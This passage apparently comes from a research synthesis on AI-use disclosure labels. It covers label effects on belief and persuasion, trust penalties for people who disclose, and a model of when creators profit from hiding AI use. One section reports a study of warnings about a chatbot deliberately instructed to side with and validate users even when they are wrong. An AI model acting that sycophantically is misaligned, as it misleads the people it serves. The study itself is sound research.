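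The maintainers decided to drop the requirement at a meeting in Prague on October 8, 2026, and by early November the published guidance no longer had a section on the tag. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, according to the news site LWN, which LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes. They suggested putting this in the cover letter, the note that introduces a set of changes to reviewers, instead of the permanent record. Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), therefore overstates the change. A human must still sign off and take full responsibility.

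In the debate that followed, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, compared banning AI with banning compilers or text editors. He was discussing bans rather than the tag, but the comparison also bears on disclosure, because even the original policy told contributors not to list compilers and editors. If an AI is the same kind of tool, it needs no mention either. Some of the postcard writers reasoned this way about Word.

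LPAR, a personal blog critical of the decision, argues that nobody will now be able to trace serious defects to AI or show which parts of the kernel humans wrote. The second point matters in the United States because, as the blog notes, the Copyright Office expects applicants to claim only the human-authored parts of a mixed work. However, the tag could not have shown which parts humans wrote either, because it appeared on only 10% of commits and marked whole commits, not the lines that came from a model.

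Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, also separates telling reviewers about AI help from naming the AI in the record. According to LWN, as quoted in a message on the Linux kernel mailing list, its policy requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to list an AI as a coauthor or add an "assisted-by" line.

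## How labels change belief in the content

A mention of AI on the cover could make the board slower to believe the charity's false surplus, but could also make them doubt a correct report. So it matters how much a label lowers belief, and whether it does so more for false content than for true content.

### The average effect

A 2026 meta-analysis by Kim, Lee and Park in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking* combined 41 effects from 31 studies of AI-labelled news. Readers found news labelled as AI's work slightly less credible than news labelled as a human's, and rated its source slightly lower. The penalty was larger when a human had actually written the article than when AI had. Experimenters often put AI labels on human-written text, so their results may overstate the penalty for text that AI wrote.

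The comparison was with a label naming a human author, so this is not quite a presence effect. A human-author label may itself raise belief, and an organisation that doesn't disclose AI use will often print no label at all.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a broader meta-analysis, compares how consumers respond to AI and to humans doing the same job. It combines 440 effects from 72 articles, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded less favourably to AI (d = −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14). Many of the effects concern AI that manages, recommends or invests, so this average is only a rough guide to how people respond to labels on text.

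The effect also varies a great deal between studies. The confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average, while a prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. Here the 95% prediction interval runs from −1.20, a very strong preference for humans, to 0.78, a strong preference for AI. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour AI. An organisation therefore can't assume that its own readers' reaction will match the average of −0.21.

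Aversion to AI also seems to have weakened. *Not all AI is created equal* reports that the average effect for judgments of performance and competence, the responses closest to belief, was −0.31 in studies from 2015 to 2019 but 0.02, almost no difference, from 2020 onwards. Feelings and behaviour still favoured humans. The paper also concludes that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but its individual comparisons support this less clearly. The average effect was −0.14 in studies that measured behaviour and −0.23 in those that didn't, a gap that could be due to chance, and it was slightly larger in studies in real settings than in the others.

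### Why comparing studies can't isolate a word

Zehnle and colleagues also grouped the effects by the kind of AI in each study.

| Kind of AI | Number of effects | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 13 | −0.83 |
| Algorithms | 215 | −0.24 |
| Assistants | 98 | −0.22 |
| Systems | 102 | −0.17 |

The differences may not amount to a ranking of words. But Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from the business school where Valenzuela is a professor, presents them under the heading "The power of the label" and concludes that the name given to AI shapes how people feel about it.

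The table can't support that conclusion, because the words weren't randomly assigned to the studies. A researcher who writes "robot" is usually studying a machine with a body, and the tasks may differ too. In the same data, the average effect was −0.80 for transport and −0.12 for operations and management. If studies of robots mostly involved driving and studies of assistants mostly involved office work, "robot" would look harmful even if the word itself had no effect. The robot average also rests on only 13 effects, and the other three averages are too close together to rank.

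Other meta-analyses give further reason for caution. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which combines 442 effects from 163 studies, reports that people's preference for AI, where it exists, is stronger for physical robots than for algorithms. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) treats robots, chatbots and algorithms as three types of agent. Comparisons among them are better understood as measuring responses to different agents than responses to different names for the same thing.

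*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study, conducted before the release of ChatGPT, in which Langer and colleagues compared terms such as "algorithm", "automated system" and "artificial intelligence" for software that makes decisions. Changing only the term strongly affected how familiar and tangible the software seemed, and it also changed ratings of fairness and trust. But the participants were judging a decision-making system rather than a text, and people's associations with "artificial intelligence" have probably changed since they began using chatbots.

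### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

Raj, Berg and Seamans later tested several descriptions of an AI author in sixteen online experiments, run between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 Americans in the final samples. Participants read a poem or a piece of fiction and were told who had written it, usually either an AI or "a participant in a prior study". They then rated its creativity, its quality and how much they enjoyed it or, in later experiments, its appeal. These ratings measure taste rather than belief, but they are some of the most direct evidence on the effects of wording.

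People generally rated the same writing lower when they thought AI had produced it. The penalty did not appear on every measure in every experiment, but it persisted despite many attempts to remove it. It was about the same whether the story was in the first or third person, whether people judged it as art or for its coherence, and whether or not they had just read an article about AI's impressive abilities. It also appeared with five prize-winning stories by human writers, so poor AI writing can't be the whole explanation.

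The researchers then tried making the AI sound more human. Some participants read that "an advanced AI model" had written the story, while others read about an AI with a name and a gender. The first test found no detectable difference. In the second, which added a picture, the human-like description made the penalty larger (p = 0.006). Two repetitions, one with even more human-like language, found no such effect, and neither did a later experiment on mixed feelings. The second test alone could easily have led the researchers to conclude that giving an AI a name makes readers like its writing less.

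Mentioning a human partner didn't help either. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read one of the prize-winning stories, described as the work of an AI, a person, or a person using an AI. Compared with the person alone, the appeal rating was 0.393 points lower for the AI and 0.390 points lower for the person using AI, so any involvement of AI seemed to lower the rating by about the same amount.

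This looks very different from the fashion-news experiment by Merle and colleagues, where readers found news labeled "AI-influenced" much more credible than news labeled "AI-generated". The difference may arise because Merle's readers had a footnote explaining how the labels divided the work, while "a participant using an AI model" could describe someone who used AI to fix a comma or someone who had it write everything from one request. Readers may also want different things from news and fiction. Raj and colleagues found that the penalty disappeared once they controlled for how authentic the writing seemed. That analysis is correlational, but it suggests why a little AI help might spoil a poem for some readers without making a news item less believable.

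Lower ratings did not clearly change what people were willing to do. In one experiment, participants could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece of writing. Labeling the first piece as written by an AI rather than a person had no detectable effect on that choice.

### Process labels and harm labels

*Labeling AI-generated media online* distinguishes process labels, which describe how content was made, from harm labels, which warn that the content may be wrong. In its two experiments, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some posts had no label, and others had a label in a small banner below the image.

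In the first experiment, the "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations. A "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 and a "False" label by 0.23. The "Manipulated" label had a reliably larger effect than "AI-Generated", but the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could have been due to chance. The labels also differed in the facts they conveyed. For example, the longer text of the "False" label mentioned a review by independent fact-checkers.

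The second experiment tested parts of the label wording separately and in combination. Some labels stated that an image was "generated using artificial intelligence", that it was "edited or digitally altered", or that it "could mislead people". Others combined the warning about misleading people with one of the other two statements. The first three figures in the table below are calculated from the published averages.

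| Information in the label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Generated using AI | −0.23 |
| Edited or digitally altered | −0.17 |
| Could mislead people | −0.21 |
| Could mislead people, and generated using AI | −0.34 |
| Could mislead people, and edited or digitally altered | −0.28 |

In this study, a plain statement about AI lowered belief about as much as an explicit warning. If the two effects added up, the combined label would have lowered belief by 0.44 instead of 0.34. Readers seem to treat "made with AI" partly as a warning, so adding an explicit warning has less effect. Participants reported that every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although a process label contains no information about that.

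The labels differed more in their effect on people's stated willingness to share or like the post. The "AI-Generated" label had no detectable effect on either in both experiments, while the three labels that didn't mention AI reduced both in the first experiment. A platform that wants to slow the spread of misleading images would therefore have a better case for a harm label, but someone would first have to find out which images are misleading, whereas a process label needs only a reliable record of how the image was made.

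### Telling true from false

Every image in those experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief counted as an improvement. A reader who distrusted everything with a label would have seemed to judge well. To see whether labels improve judgment, researchers also need to test them on true content.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* reports an experiment with a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Random sampling makes the results easier to generalise than those from volunteer panels. Participants read a reasonable article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small "AI" icon. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points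 on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on worry about misinformation in general.

The size of the drop depended on what people had read beforehand. Half the participants first read a short, neutral text explaining that generative AI exists and that news media had started using it. Among them, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 among the others. The researchers had expected the text to increase the penalty. They suggest that it made AI seem more normal, so the label was less surprising. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, but if they are right, the penalty should shrink as people get used to AI.

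Lin and Zhang (2026) tested the same AI label on true and false posts. In spring 2024, 433 people in China each rated eight posts on food safety and disease, all written by ChatGPT in the style of the social network Weibo. Half the posts were accurate and half repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Each post could appear with or without a line of red text at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

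The label lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of the false ones by 0.71. Participants rated true posts about 0.84 points above false ones without the label, but slightly below them with it, so their ratings no longer showed that they could tell the two apart. Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, but also with coldness, which makes careful explanations less credible. They add that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in many Western countries. People with more negative attitudes to AI did show a smaller rise in belief in the false posts about food.

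It would be rash to base a labelling rule on this result, because the experiment used only four false posts and the effect varied a lot between topics. The label raised belief in false posts about food by about one point, which implies a rise of only about 0.4 for those about disease. Most other experiments have found that labels lower belief in false content or leave it unchanged. Repeating the experiment with many more posts, in China and elsewhere, would show whether the reversal is real.

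Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a larger set of 24 posts, each pairing an image with a caption that made a claim. The image was either AI-made or human-made and the claim either true or false, with six posts for each combination. The 1,354 participants, from the United States and the European Union, judged whether each claim was true. One group saw no labels, and a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For the third group, the label was missing from one in three AI images and wrongly added to one in three human-made images.

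The labels helped slightly in the case that worries lawmakers most, a false claim accompanied by an AI image. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. But people in the groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. They appeared to treat a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true.

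Those gains and losses can be combined into a single measure of how well people tell true from false. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, calls it sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often has a d′ of zero, and a higher d′ means the person is better at telling them apart. Unlike a count of correct answers, d′ does not change just because a person is more inclined to answer "false".

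Average sensitivity (d′) was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At the level of caution typical in the study, people would believe about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them. The loss was tiny and only just significant (p = 0.046). The experiment is good evidence that labels don't improve judgment across a mixed set of posts, but weaker evidence that they make it worse.

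The mix of posts also matters. Half of the AI images in the experiment accompanied true claims, so a correct label did not indicate whether a claim was true. On a platform where most AI images accompanied false claims, judging claims by their labels would help people. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also asked participants to identify false claims, which may have encouraged them to use the labels as clues. Altay and Gilardi labelled some headlines as AI-generated and detected no change in belief in the unlabelled ones. The results may differ because images work differently from headlines, or because asking people to spot falsehoods makes them read more into a missing label.

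### Believing a text and being influenced by it

A board member could doubt a report's accuracy and still vote for what it recommends. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured how much messages changed people's support for policies. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans stated their support for a policy, such as paying college athletes or importing medicines, before and after reading a message in favour of it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written all the messages, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

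The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who read the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, and 1.04 points less than those who thought a human expert had written the message. Both differences could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with no label excludes a loss of more than about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the messages' effect. Of the people told that an AI was the author, 94.6% believed it. Older participants were an exception to the overall result and moved less with the AI label than with the human one.

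Gallegos and colleagues also asked people how accurate the message was, and the label had no detectable effect on that either, so the study does not show that people distrusted the message and were persuaded anyway. Their label described the author as an "expert AI model", which may have reassured people in a way that "AI-generated" would not. The messages were also arguments built on evidence, which readers can partly judge for themselves, whereas a board member reading a table of grant income has to trust the numbers unless they check the ledgers.

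The experiment with the British article on basic income comes closer to separating belief from influence. The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy, but support for the policy was almost identical in the two groups. But the researchers measured support only after people had read the article, and everyone read some version of it. If the article hadn't changed anyone's mind, there was no influence for the label to reduce.

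*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* makes the strongest claim that a label can reduce people's trust in a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. Participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to take the participant's side. Explicit warnings that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" reduced trust in it. One version of the warning added that this harms people's relationships and well-being. Neither version had a statistically significant effect on how right people thought they were or on their willingness to repair the conflict.

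The title overstates the results. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, which was not. These effects are so similar that the contrast may mostly reflect which ones passed the significance threshold. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, but the confidence intervals for belief in being right extend to a reduction of about 0.20. The experiment shows that the warnings had little effect on people's view of their own conduct, but it can't show that they had none.

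### Adding that a human checked the work

Readers may distrust AI content even when a disclosure says that a person checked it. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a test that the American organisation, which helps newsrooms build trust, ran with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota. Ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland added disclosures to real stories, and most of the disclosures mentioned that a journalist had reviewed the work. In a survey linked from the disclosures, 42% of respondents said the information made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said it made them more likely to.

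Those respondents chose to answer a survey about AI, so many of them probably had strong opinions. There was also no comparison group that saw the same stories without the review statement. A separate experiment, with a sample closer to the American public, provided one. Its participants read a story with one of six treatments:

- no label
- a label stating that no AI was used
- a label stating that AI was used
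- the same label with an explanation of how
- that label with a statement of human review
- that label with the reason for using AI

Among people who saw that AI was used, confidence in the news organisation and comfort with the label rose as the label became more detailed. People also noticed the longest labels most. If noticing AI use lowers confidence, this should have lowered confidence among people shown the longer labels, so detail may reassure people more than it appears to. However, even with detailed labels, confidence remained lower than among people who saw no label or one stating that no AI was used.

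The sequence also makes it hard to tell how much of the rise in ratings came from the statement about human review. Trusting News reports a rise across the whole series, but the best test would compare the label explaining how AI was used with the one that added human review. People rated the organisation and the label, so the ratings don't show whether they believed the story more.

Telling readers that a person reviewed the content can also reassure them too much. If the charity had truthfully added "reviewed by our analyst" to its cover, and this had increased trust as newsrooms hope, the board would have become more confident in a surplus that didn't exist.

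### What could reconcile the results

Some of these findings conflict less than they seem to. If people take an AI label as a mild sign that something is wrong, labels will look helpful in an experiment that uses only misleading images and harmful in one that uses a sound article. In an experiment with both kinds of content, the gains and losses will roughly cancel out. This would explain the results for the misleading images, the basic income article and, for the most part, the 24 mixed posts. It would not explain why the label raised belief in Lin and Zhang's false health posts.

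An AI label may also do worse when compared with a named human expert than with no label, because the expert's name itself adds credibility. Gallegos and colleagues made both comparisons and found a larger gap with the human expert, although neither gap was reliable. The creative-writing experiments and the news meta-analysis compared AI with humans, so the penalties they found may be larger than those an organisation would face for adding a disclosure to an unsigned report.

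Chance explains some of the remaining disagreement. If a label always lowered belief by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment with 100 people in each group would detect that drop only about 29% of the time. Ten such experiments would typically produce about three significant results and seven null ones. A reviewer could easily call these results mixed, although every experiment studied the same effect. Larger experiments therefore deserve more weight, and most of those that measured belief found small drops.

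It is harder to know how much familiarity has changed readers' reactions. Many of these experiments took place in 2023 and 2024, when AI labels were still new to many readers. The British result suggests that even a brief introduction to AI could reduce the penalty, and average aversion seems to have fallen over the past decade. But Raj and colleagues saw no sign that the penalty for creative writing faded over fifteen months of testing, and Merle and colleagues still found large differences between labels in October 2025.

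None of these experiments tested role words such as "tool" and "employee" on both true and false content. Doing so with the charity's report would mean printing one version with the duplicated grant and one without it, each with all four covers. If "employee" made the board doubt both versions equally, it would only have made them more suspicious. It would have improved their judgment only if they doubted the wrong version more than the correct one.

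## Trust in the person who discloses, and the incentive to say less

Readers can trust a text and still think less of its creator for using AI. Rae (2024), in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*, measured these judgments separately in an early experiment with 1,641 people. Each participant read three short pieces of the same kind, such as news stories or jokes. People had written all of them, but Rae randomly labeled each as the work of a human, a human with AI assistance, or an AI. Contrary to Rae's expectations, the label had no detectable effect on how original, trustworthy or well presented participants found the text. But when they thought the creator had used AI, they were less satisfied, considered the creator less qualified and assumed the creator had put in less effort.

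People often use AI to save work, so it is reasonable to infer that someone who discloses using it put in less effort. Inferring that they are less qualified is harder to justify, because experts can use AI to save time too.

Creators might also lose standing simply because they had help, so McGuire, in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, compares people who worked with an AI to people who worked with another person. Across three experiments and a field survey, evaluators rated the work about equally but judged the creators who had worked with AI more negatively.

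### Thirteen experiments on trust

The largest project on this question is *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust in the person or firm fell after disclosure in every experiment, according to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, Schilke and Reimann's own summary, adds that the tasks included routine emails, job application letters and estimates of tax refunds, and that the participants included legal analysts and hiring managers.

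In the grading experiment, students had less trust in a teacher who used AI than in one who used a human teaching assistant or said nothing about help. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann (2025) on “The transparency dilemma”*, describes this result and also quotes a finding that people trusted a person who disclosed AI use even less than an AI doing the same task alone. Dislike of algorithms alone would not explain the second finding, because people should then trust a person working with an AI less than a person alone but more than an AI alone.

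People with positive attitudes to technology, and those who thought AI was accurate, lost less trust. Frequent AI use did not make people more forgiving. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and even when people already knew that AI was involved. That last finding suggests disclosure can reduce trust by drawing attention to AI use, as well as by revealing it.

### Why trust might fall

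Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone's conduct is proper in its setting. People expect professionals to do certain work personally, and admitting to AI use suggests they didn't. According to Glessmer's notes, people gain very little trust by meeting such expectations but lose a lot by violating them, so the credit for honesty doesn't make up for the loss.

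In 2026 the same researchers, Schilke and Reimann, tested this explanation more closely in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* The paper divides legitimacy into three perceptions: that a way of working is typical, that the person is committed to the job, and that the person is authentic. They first asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Of these, 76 (58%) had concerns about whether this was appropriate, and their explanations matched the three perceptions, but the questions had encouraged this. One defined a kind of legitimacy as being "seen as common practice", and several people replied that using ChatGPT wasn't common practice. The interviews therefore don't show that people think in these terms without prompting.

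The experiment that followed is better evidence. In it, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and saw a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half saw that the director had used ChatGPT to draft it, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anywhere from very small to large.

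A fall from 2.81 to 2.38 is 15%, so the drops of 16% to 20% in the earlier experiments could be medium-sized effects if ratings there varied by a similar amount. But such percentages depend on where the scale starts. If every rating had been one point higher, the same gap would have been a fall of 11%.

People who saw the disclosure also rated the director as less typical, less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that readers first notice something unusual and then doubt the person's commitment and authenticity. Their statistical model fits this sequence, but they acknowledge that it can't establish the order. Participants who disliked the letter might have rated the director lower on every question. People also expect personal care in a dismissal letter, which few expect in a table of grant income.

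If unfamiliarity starts the process, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal. This could take a while, since frequent users were no more forgiving, which suggests that using AI oneself is not enough.

### Softer wording and being found out

In their 2025 experiments, Schilke and Reimann also tested milder disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust still declined in every case, according to Ober. EGADE says that calling AI "just a tool" does not prevent the loss either.

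These results show that even a softly worded disclosure lowers trust compared with silence, which is a presence effect, but not whether it lowers trust less than a blunt one. Suppose people rate their trust in the analyst at 5.0 when the cover has no disclosure, 4.0 when it reads "AI-generated" and 4.7 when it reads "AI only proofread this report". Both disclosures reduce trust, but the loss is 70% smaller with the softer one. The two phrases also describe different uses of AI, so the gap between them wouldn't be purely an effect of wording. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a paper on crowdfunding, points out that existing research has treated disclosure as a yes-or-no choice, a design that can't compare one phrasing with another.

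Trust was lowest when someone else exposed a person's AI use, for example through an AI detector. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy". Whether it is better depends on how likely exposure is, which their experiments don't measure.

### Personal letters and factual reports

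The penalty also depends on the kind of text. Nakano and colleagues had Japanese participants rate a writer on seven-point scales before and after learning AI's supposed share of the text. The study used 18 texts with six different purposes, with descriptive texts, such as an encyclopaedia entry, as the baseline. For personal messages, such as a thank-you letter, the writer's ratings fell about a third of a point more than for descriptive texts on trustworthiness and competence, and about half a point more on caring and likability. For persuasive and imaginative texts, competence ratings fell about a quarter of a point less than for descriptive ones.

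The extra loss for personal messages did not detectably grow with AI's share, so even a little AI help may seem out of place in them. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter after learning that AI had contributed 10% of it. With factual texts, people more often questioned the writer's credibility or expertise. Of the 144 comments that did so, 39 concerned descriptive texts and only 7 concerned personal messages. The charity's analyst is therefore more likely to seem incompetent than cold.

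Readers who rated their own AI skills more highly were generally more tolerant as AI's share rose. This doesn't necessarily contradict Schilke and Reimann's finding about frequent users, because a person can use AI every day without understanding it well.

These losses may be larger than those from an upfront disclosure. The researchers revealed the AI's share after participants had already formed an impression of the writer, which is closer to the writer being found out than to disclosing AI use at the start. Still, the results extend the evidence to another country. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that all the disclosure experiments it reviews, including Schilke and Reimann's, used American, Dutch or British samples.

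### Famous creators and people who deny using AI

A good reputation might protect someone who discloses AI use, or it might raise expectations and make the disclosure more damaging. Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent tested this by playing people the same short piece of music, supposedly from a video game soundtrack. They told some that the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it and others that a first-year music student had. Some in each group also read that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology". Carnevale reports in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI* (2026) that the disclosure damaged both composers' reputations. Zimmer's fame helped in one respect, because people assumed he had relied on AI less than the student had.

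So people guessed differently about how much work the AI did when the same phrase came with a different name. A respected analyst who writes "in collaboration with AI" may get credit for more of a report than a new employee who did the same work.

Their second experiment concerned an advertising employee with a strong reputation for creativity. In different versions, the employee disclosed using AI for creative work, said that AI helped only with administrative tasks such as scheduling, rejected AI because creative ideas should be a person's own, or did not mention AI at all. Disclosing AI use harmed the employee's reputation. Saying that AI helped only with administrative tasks reduced the harm slightly, according to FIU's *AI may boost productivity* (2026), a university press release. The reduction is surprisingly small, since using AI to schedule a meeting has no bearing on who had the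 ideas.

Denying AI use brought no advantage over saying nothing, so people who avoid AI may gain little by announcing it, though this test made an advantage hard to detect. The employee already had an excellent reputation, which left little room for improvement, and the denial included an opinion about creativity that some people may have found self-righteous. Nakano and colleagues found that some readers praised a writer more after learning that AI had written 0% of the text. But this evidence comes from selected comments by people the researchers had just prompted to think about AI, so it doesn't show that denying AI use works better than saying nothing.

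### When it pays to say less

If disclosure costs trust and silence doesn't, people have a reason to stay silent unless they expect to be caught. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, formalise this choice for creators on a platform such as YouTube. Two numbers describe the audience's reaction:

- The credibility discount, f, is the fraction of a work's value that viewers still see in it once they know AI made it. Despite the name, a lower f means a harsher discount.
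- The trust discount, k, is a further multiplier that applies if the creator hid the AI use and the platform detected it.

If v is the quality of the AI work and viewers would give a handmade work a value of 1, an openly labelled AI work is worth f × v to them, and one whose creator was caught hiding it is worth f × k × v. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue. Making the work by hand costs c, and making it with AI costs a fraction δ of that. The platform detects AI use with probability β and fines those who hid it an amount p. The creator's expected profit from each choice is then:

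Work by hand: (1 − r) − c

Use AI and disclose it: (1 − r) × f × v − δ × c

Use AI and hide it: (1 − r) × [β × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v] − δ × c

Suppose a handmade article earns $1,000 and an AI article is just as good, so v is 1. The platform keeps 30% of revenue, and an article costs $500 to write by hand or $200 with AI. The platform catches 60% of hidden AI use, k is 0.8, and the fine takes $100 off the article's revenue before the platform's cut. (Wu and colleagues use the same values of r, c, β and k in their figures.) If f is 0.6, a disclosed AI article earns $600, of which the creator keeps $420, or $220 after costs. A hidden one earns $1,000 if the platform misses it and $380 if the platform catches it, for an average of $628. The creator keeps about $440 of that, or $240 after costs, so hiding the AI use earns the creator about $20 more on average than disclosing it.

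The model has no option to disclose in milder terms, but it is easy to add one. In this extension, the creator labels a fully AI-written article "AI-assisted". Viewers then keep a larger fraction of its value, g, unless someone reveals how much the AI really did, which happens with probability q. After such a revelation, viewers apply f and k as before. The expected profit is:

Use AI and understate it: (1 − r) × [q × f × k × v + (1 − q) × g × v] − δ × c

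Let q be 20%. This is lower than the 60% risk of detection because a creator who has admitted some AI use has less to hide from a detector. Let g = f + 0.15.

| Choice | Profit if f = 0.4 | Profit if f = 0.6 | Profit if f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Use AI and disclose it plainly | $80 | $220 | $360 |
| Use AI and hide it | $172 | $240 | $307 |
| Use AI and call it "AI-assisted" (extension) | $153 | $287 | $422 |

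With only the original three choices, the creator works by hand when the audience is harsh, hides AI use when the audience is moderate, and discloses it when the audience is tolerant. When the milder phrase is also available, a creator facing a moderate audience admits some AI use, but one facing a tolerant audience has a reason to stop being candid. A rule that accepts "AI-assisted" for any amount of AI work could therefore lead to more disclosures but make them less informative.

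This depends on g being higher than f. If readers discounted "assisted" as heavily as "generated", the milder phrase would gain the creator nothing and add a risk of exposure. The gap between the two labels in the fashion-news experiment by Merle and colleagues suggests that some readers treat them differently, and some AI systems apparently do too. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no evidence that AI reviewers of research papers penalised authors for disclosing AI assistance. Some reviewers penalised a statement that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all penalised a statement that AI had done everything. Reviewers might have good reason to treat these statements differently, because they describe different amounts of work. But if nobody can check which statement is true, authors benefit from choosing the mildest.

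In the interviews for *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, several researchers preferred to describe their AI use in abstract terms because they worried about readers' reactions, and one planned to "keep it high level". A vague statement can also fail if the audience can see more AI use than it discloses. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), an analysis of Steam game reviews, reports that developers get no credit for partial openness, such as disclosing AI audio when players can also see signs of AI in the artwork. In the model, that would mean a high q, the chance of exposure. With the moderate audience, "AI-assisted" becomes worse for the discloser than silence once q passes about 45%.

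By the same arithmetic, if there were no fine and f were 0.6, the creator in the example would expect more profit from disclosing than from hiding only if the chance of being caught were above 77%. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that even the best AI detectors are often less than 80% accurate. So although being caught may be the worst outcome for trust, a creator looking only at expected profit could still reasonably risk it. At a 60% chance of detection, a fine of about $147 would make disclosure the better choice.

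A platform may not want to set such a fine. In the model, the platform's best penalty falls to zero once AI content becomes valuable enough, because the platform earns commission on that content and labels reduce its value. Wu and colleagues also find that mandatory disclosure always lowers creators' total profit, even where it benefits the platform. The model includes only financial motives, though many people disclose because they think they should.

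### Whether disclosing weakens the sense of duty

Disclosure could also change how the discloser behaves. An analyst who has written "AI-generated" on the cover may feel that the board has had fair warning and check the totals less carefully. This idea comes from research on conflicts of interest, such as that of an adviser who earns a commission on the product he recommends. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosing such a conflict can make advice more biased. Advisers may feel morally entitled to exaggerate once they have disclosed the conflict, and they may also exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect from clients. Clients generally don't discount the advice enough. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both motives further.

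The parallel with AI is only partial. A biased adviser benefits when the client is misled, whereas the charity's analyst gains only the time saved by not checking for the duplicated grant. The strategic motive also has no obvious equivalent, since an analyst can't make up for the board's doubts by exaggerating a total. The feeling of licence might carry over, but it could lead to carelessness instead of bias.

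The closest experiments on AI tested a different mechanism. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, a study led by Ekaterina Jussupow of TU Darmstadt, people made pictures with an image generator. Among those who expected members of the public to judge their pictures, participants who thought the judges would learn about the AI use wrote prompts with 31.9% fewer words and reported 13.9% less effort, according to Rhein-Main-Universitäten's *When Transparency Changes Creativity*. Evaluators found these pictures more novel but less attractive.

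Jussupow and colleagues attribute this to a fear of losing credit. Creators who expected the audience to overlook their contribution contributed less. With expert judges, the differences were small and not statistically significant. This fits a fear of losing credit better than it fits moral licensing, because a clear conscience should have much the same effect whoever receives the disclosure.

The experiments show that a disclosure requirement can change the work before anyone reads the label, but they measured creative effort, not the care people take to avoid errors. To test for licensing directly, researchers could give analysts an AI draft that lists one grant twice, tell half of them at the start that the cover will disclose the AI's role, and count how many in each group find the duplicate. They would also need to ask how responsible the analysts felt for errors, because those who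 expected no credit for the report might check it less carefully for that reason alone.

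## Whether the wording changes how carefully people check

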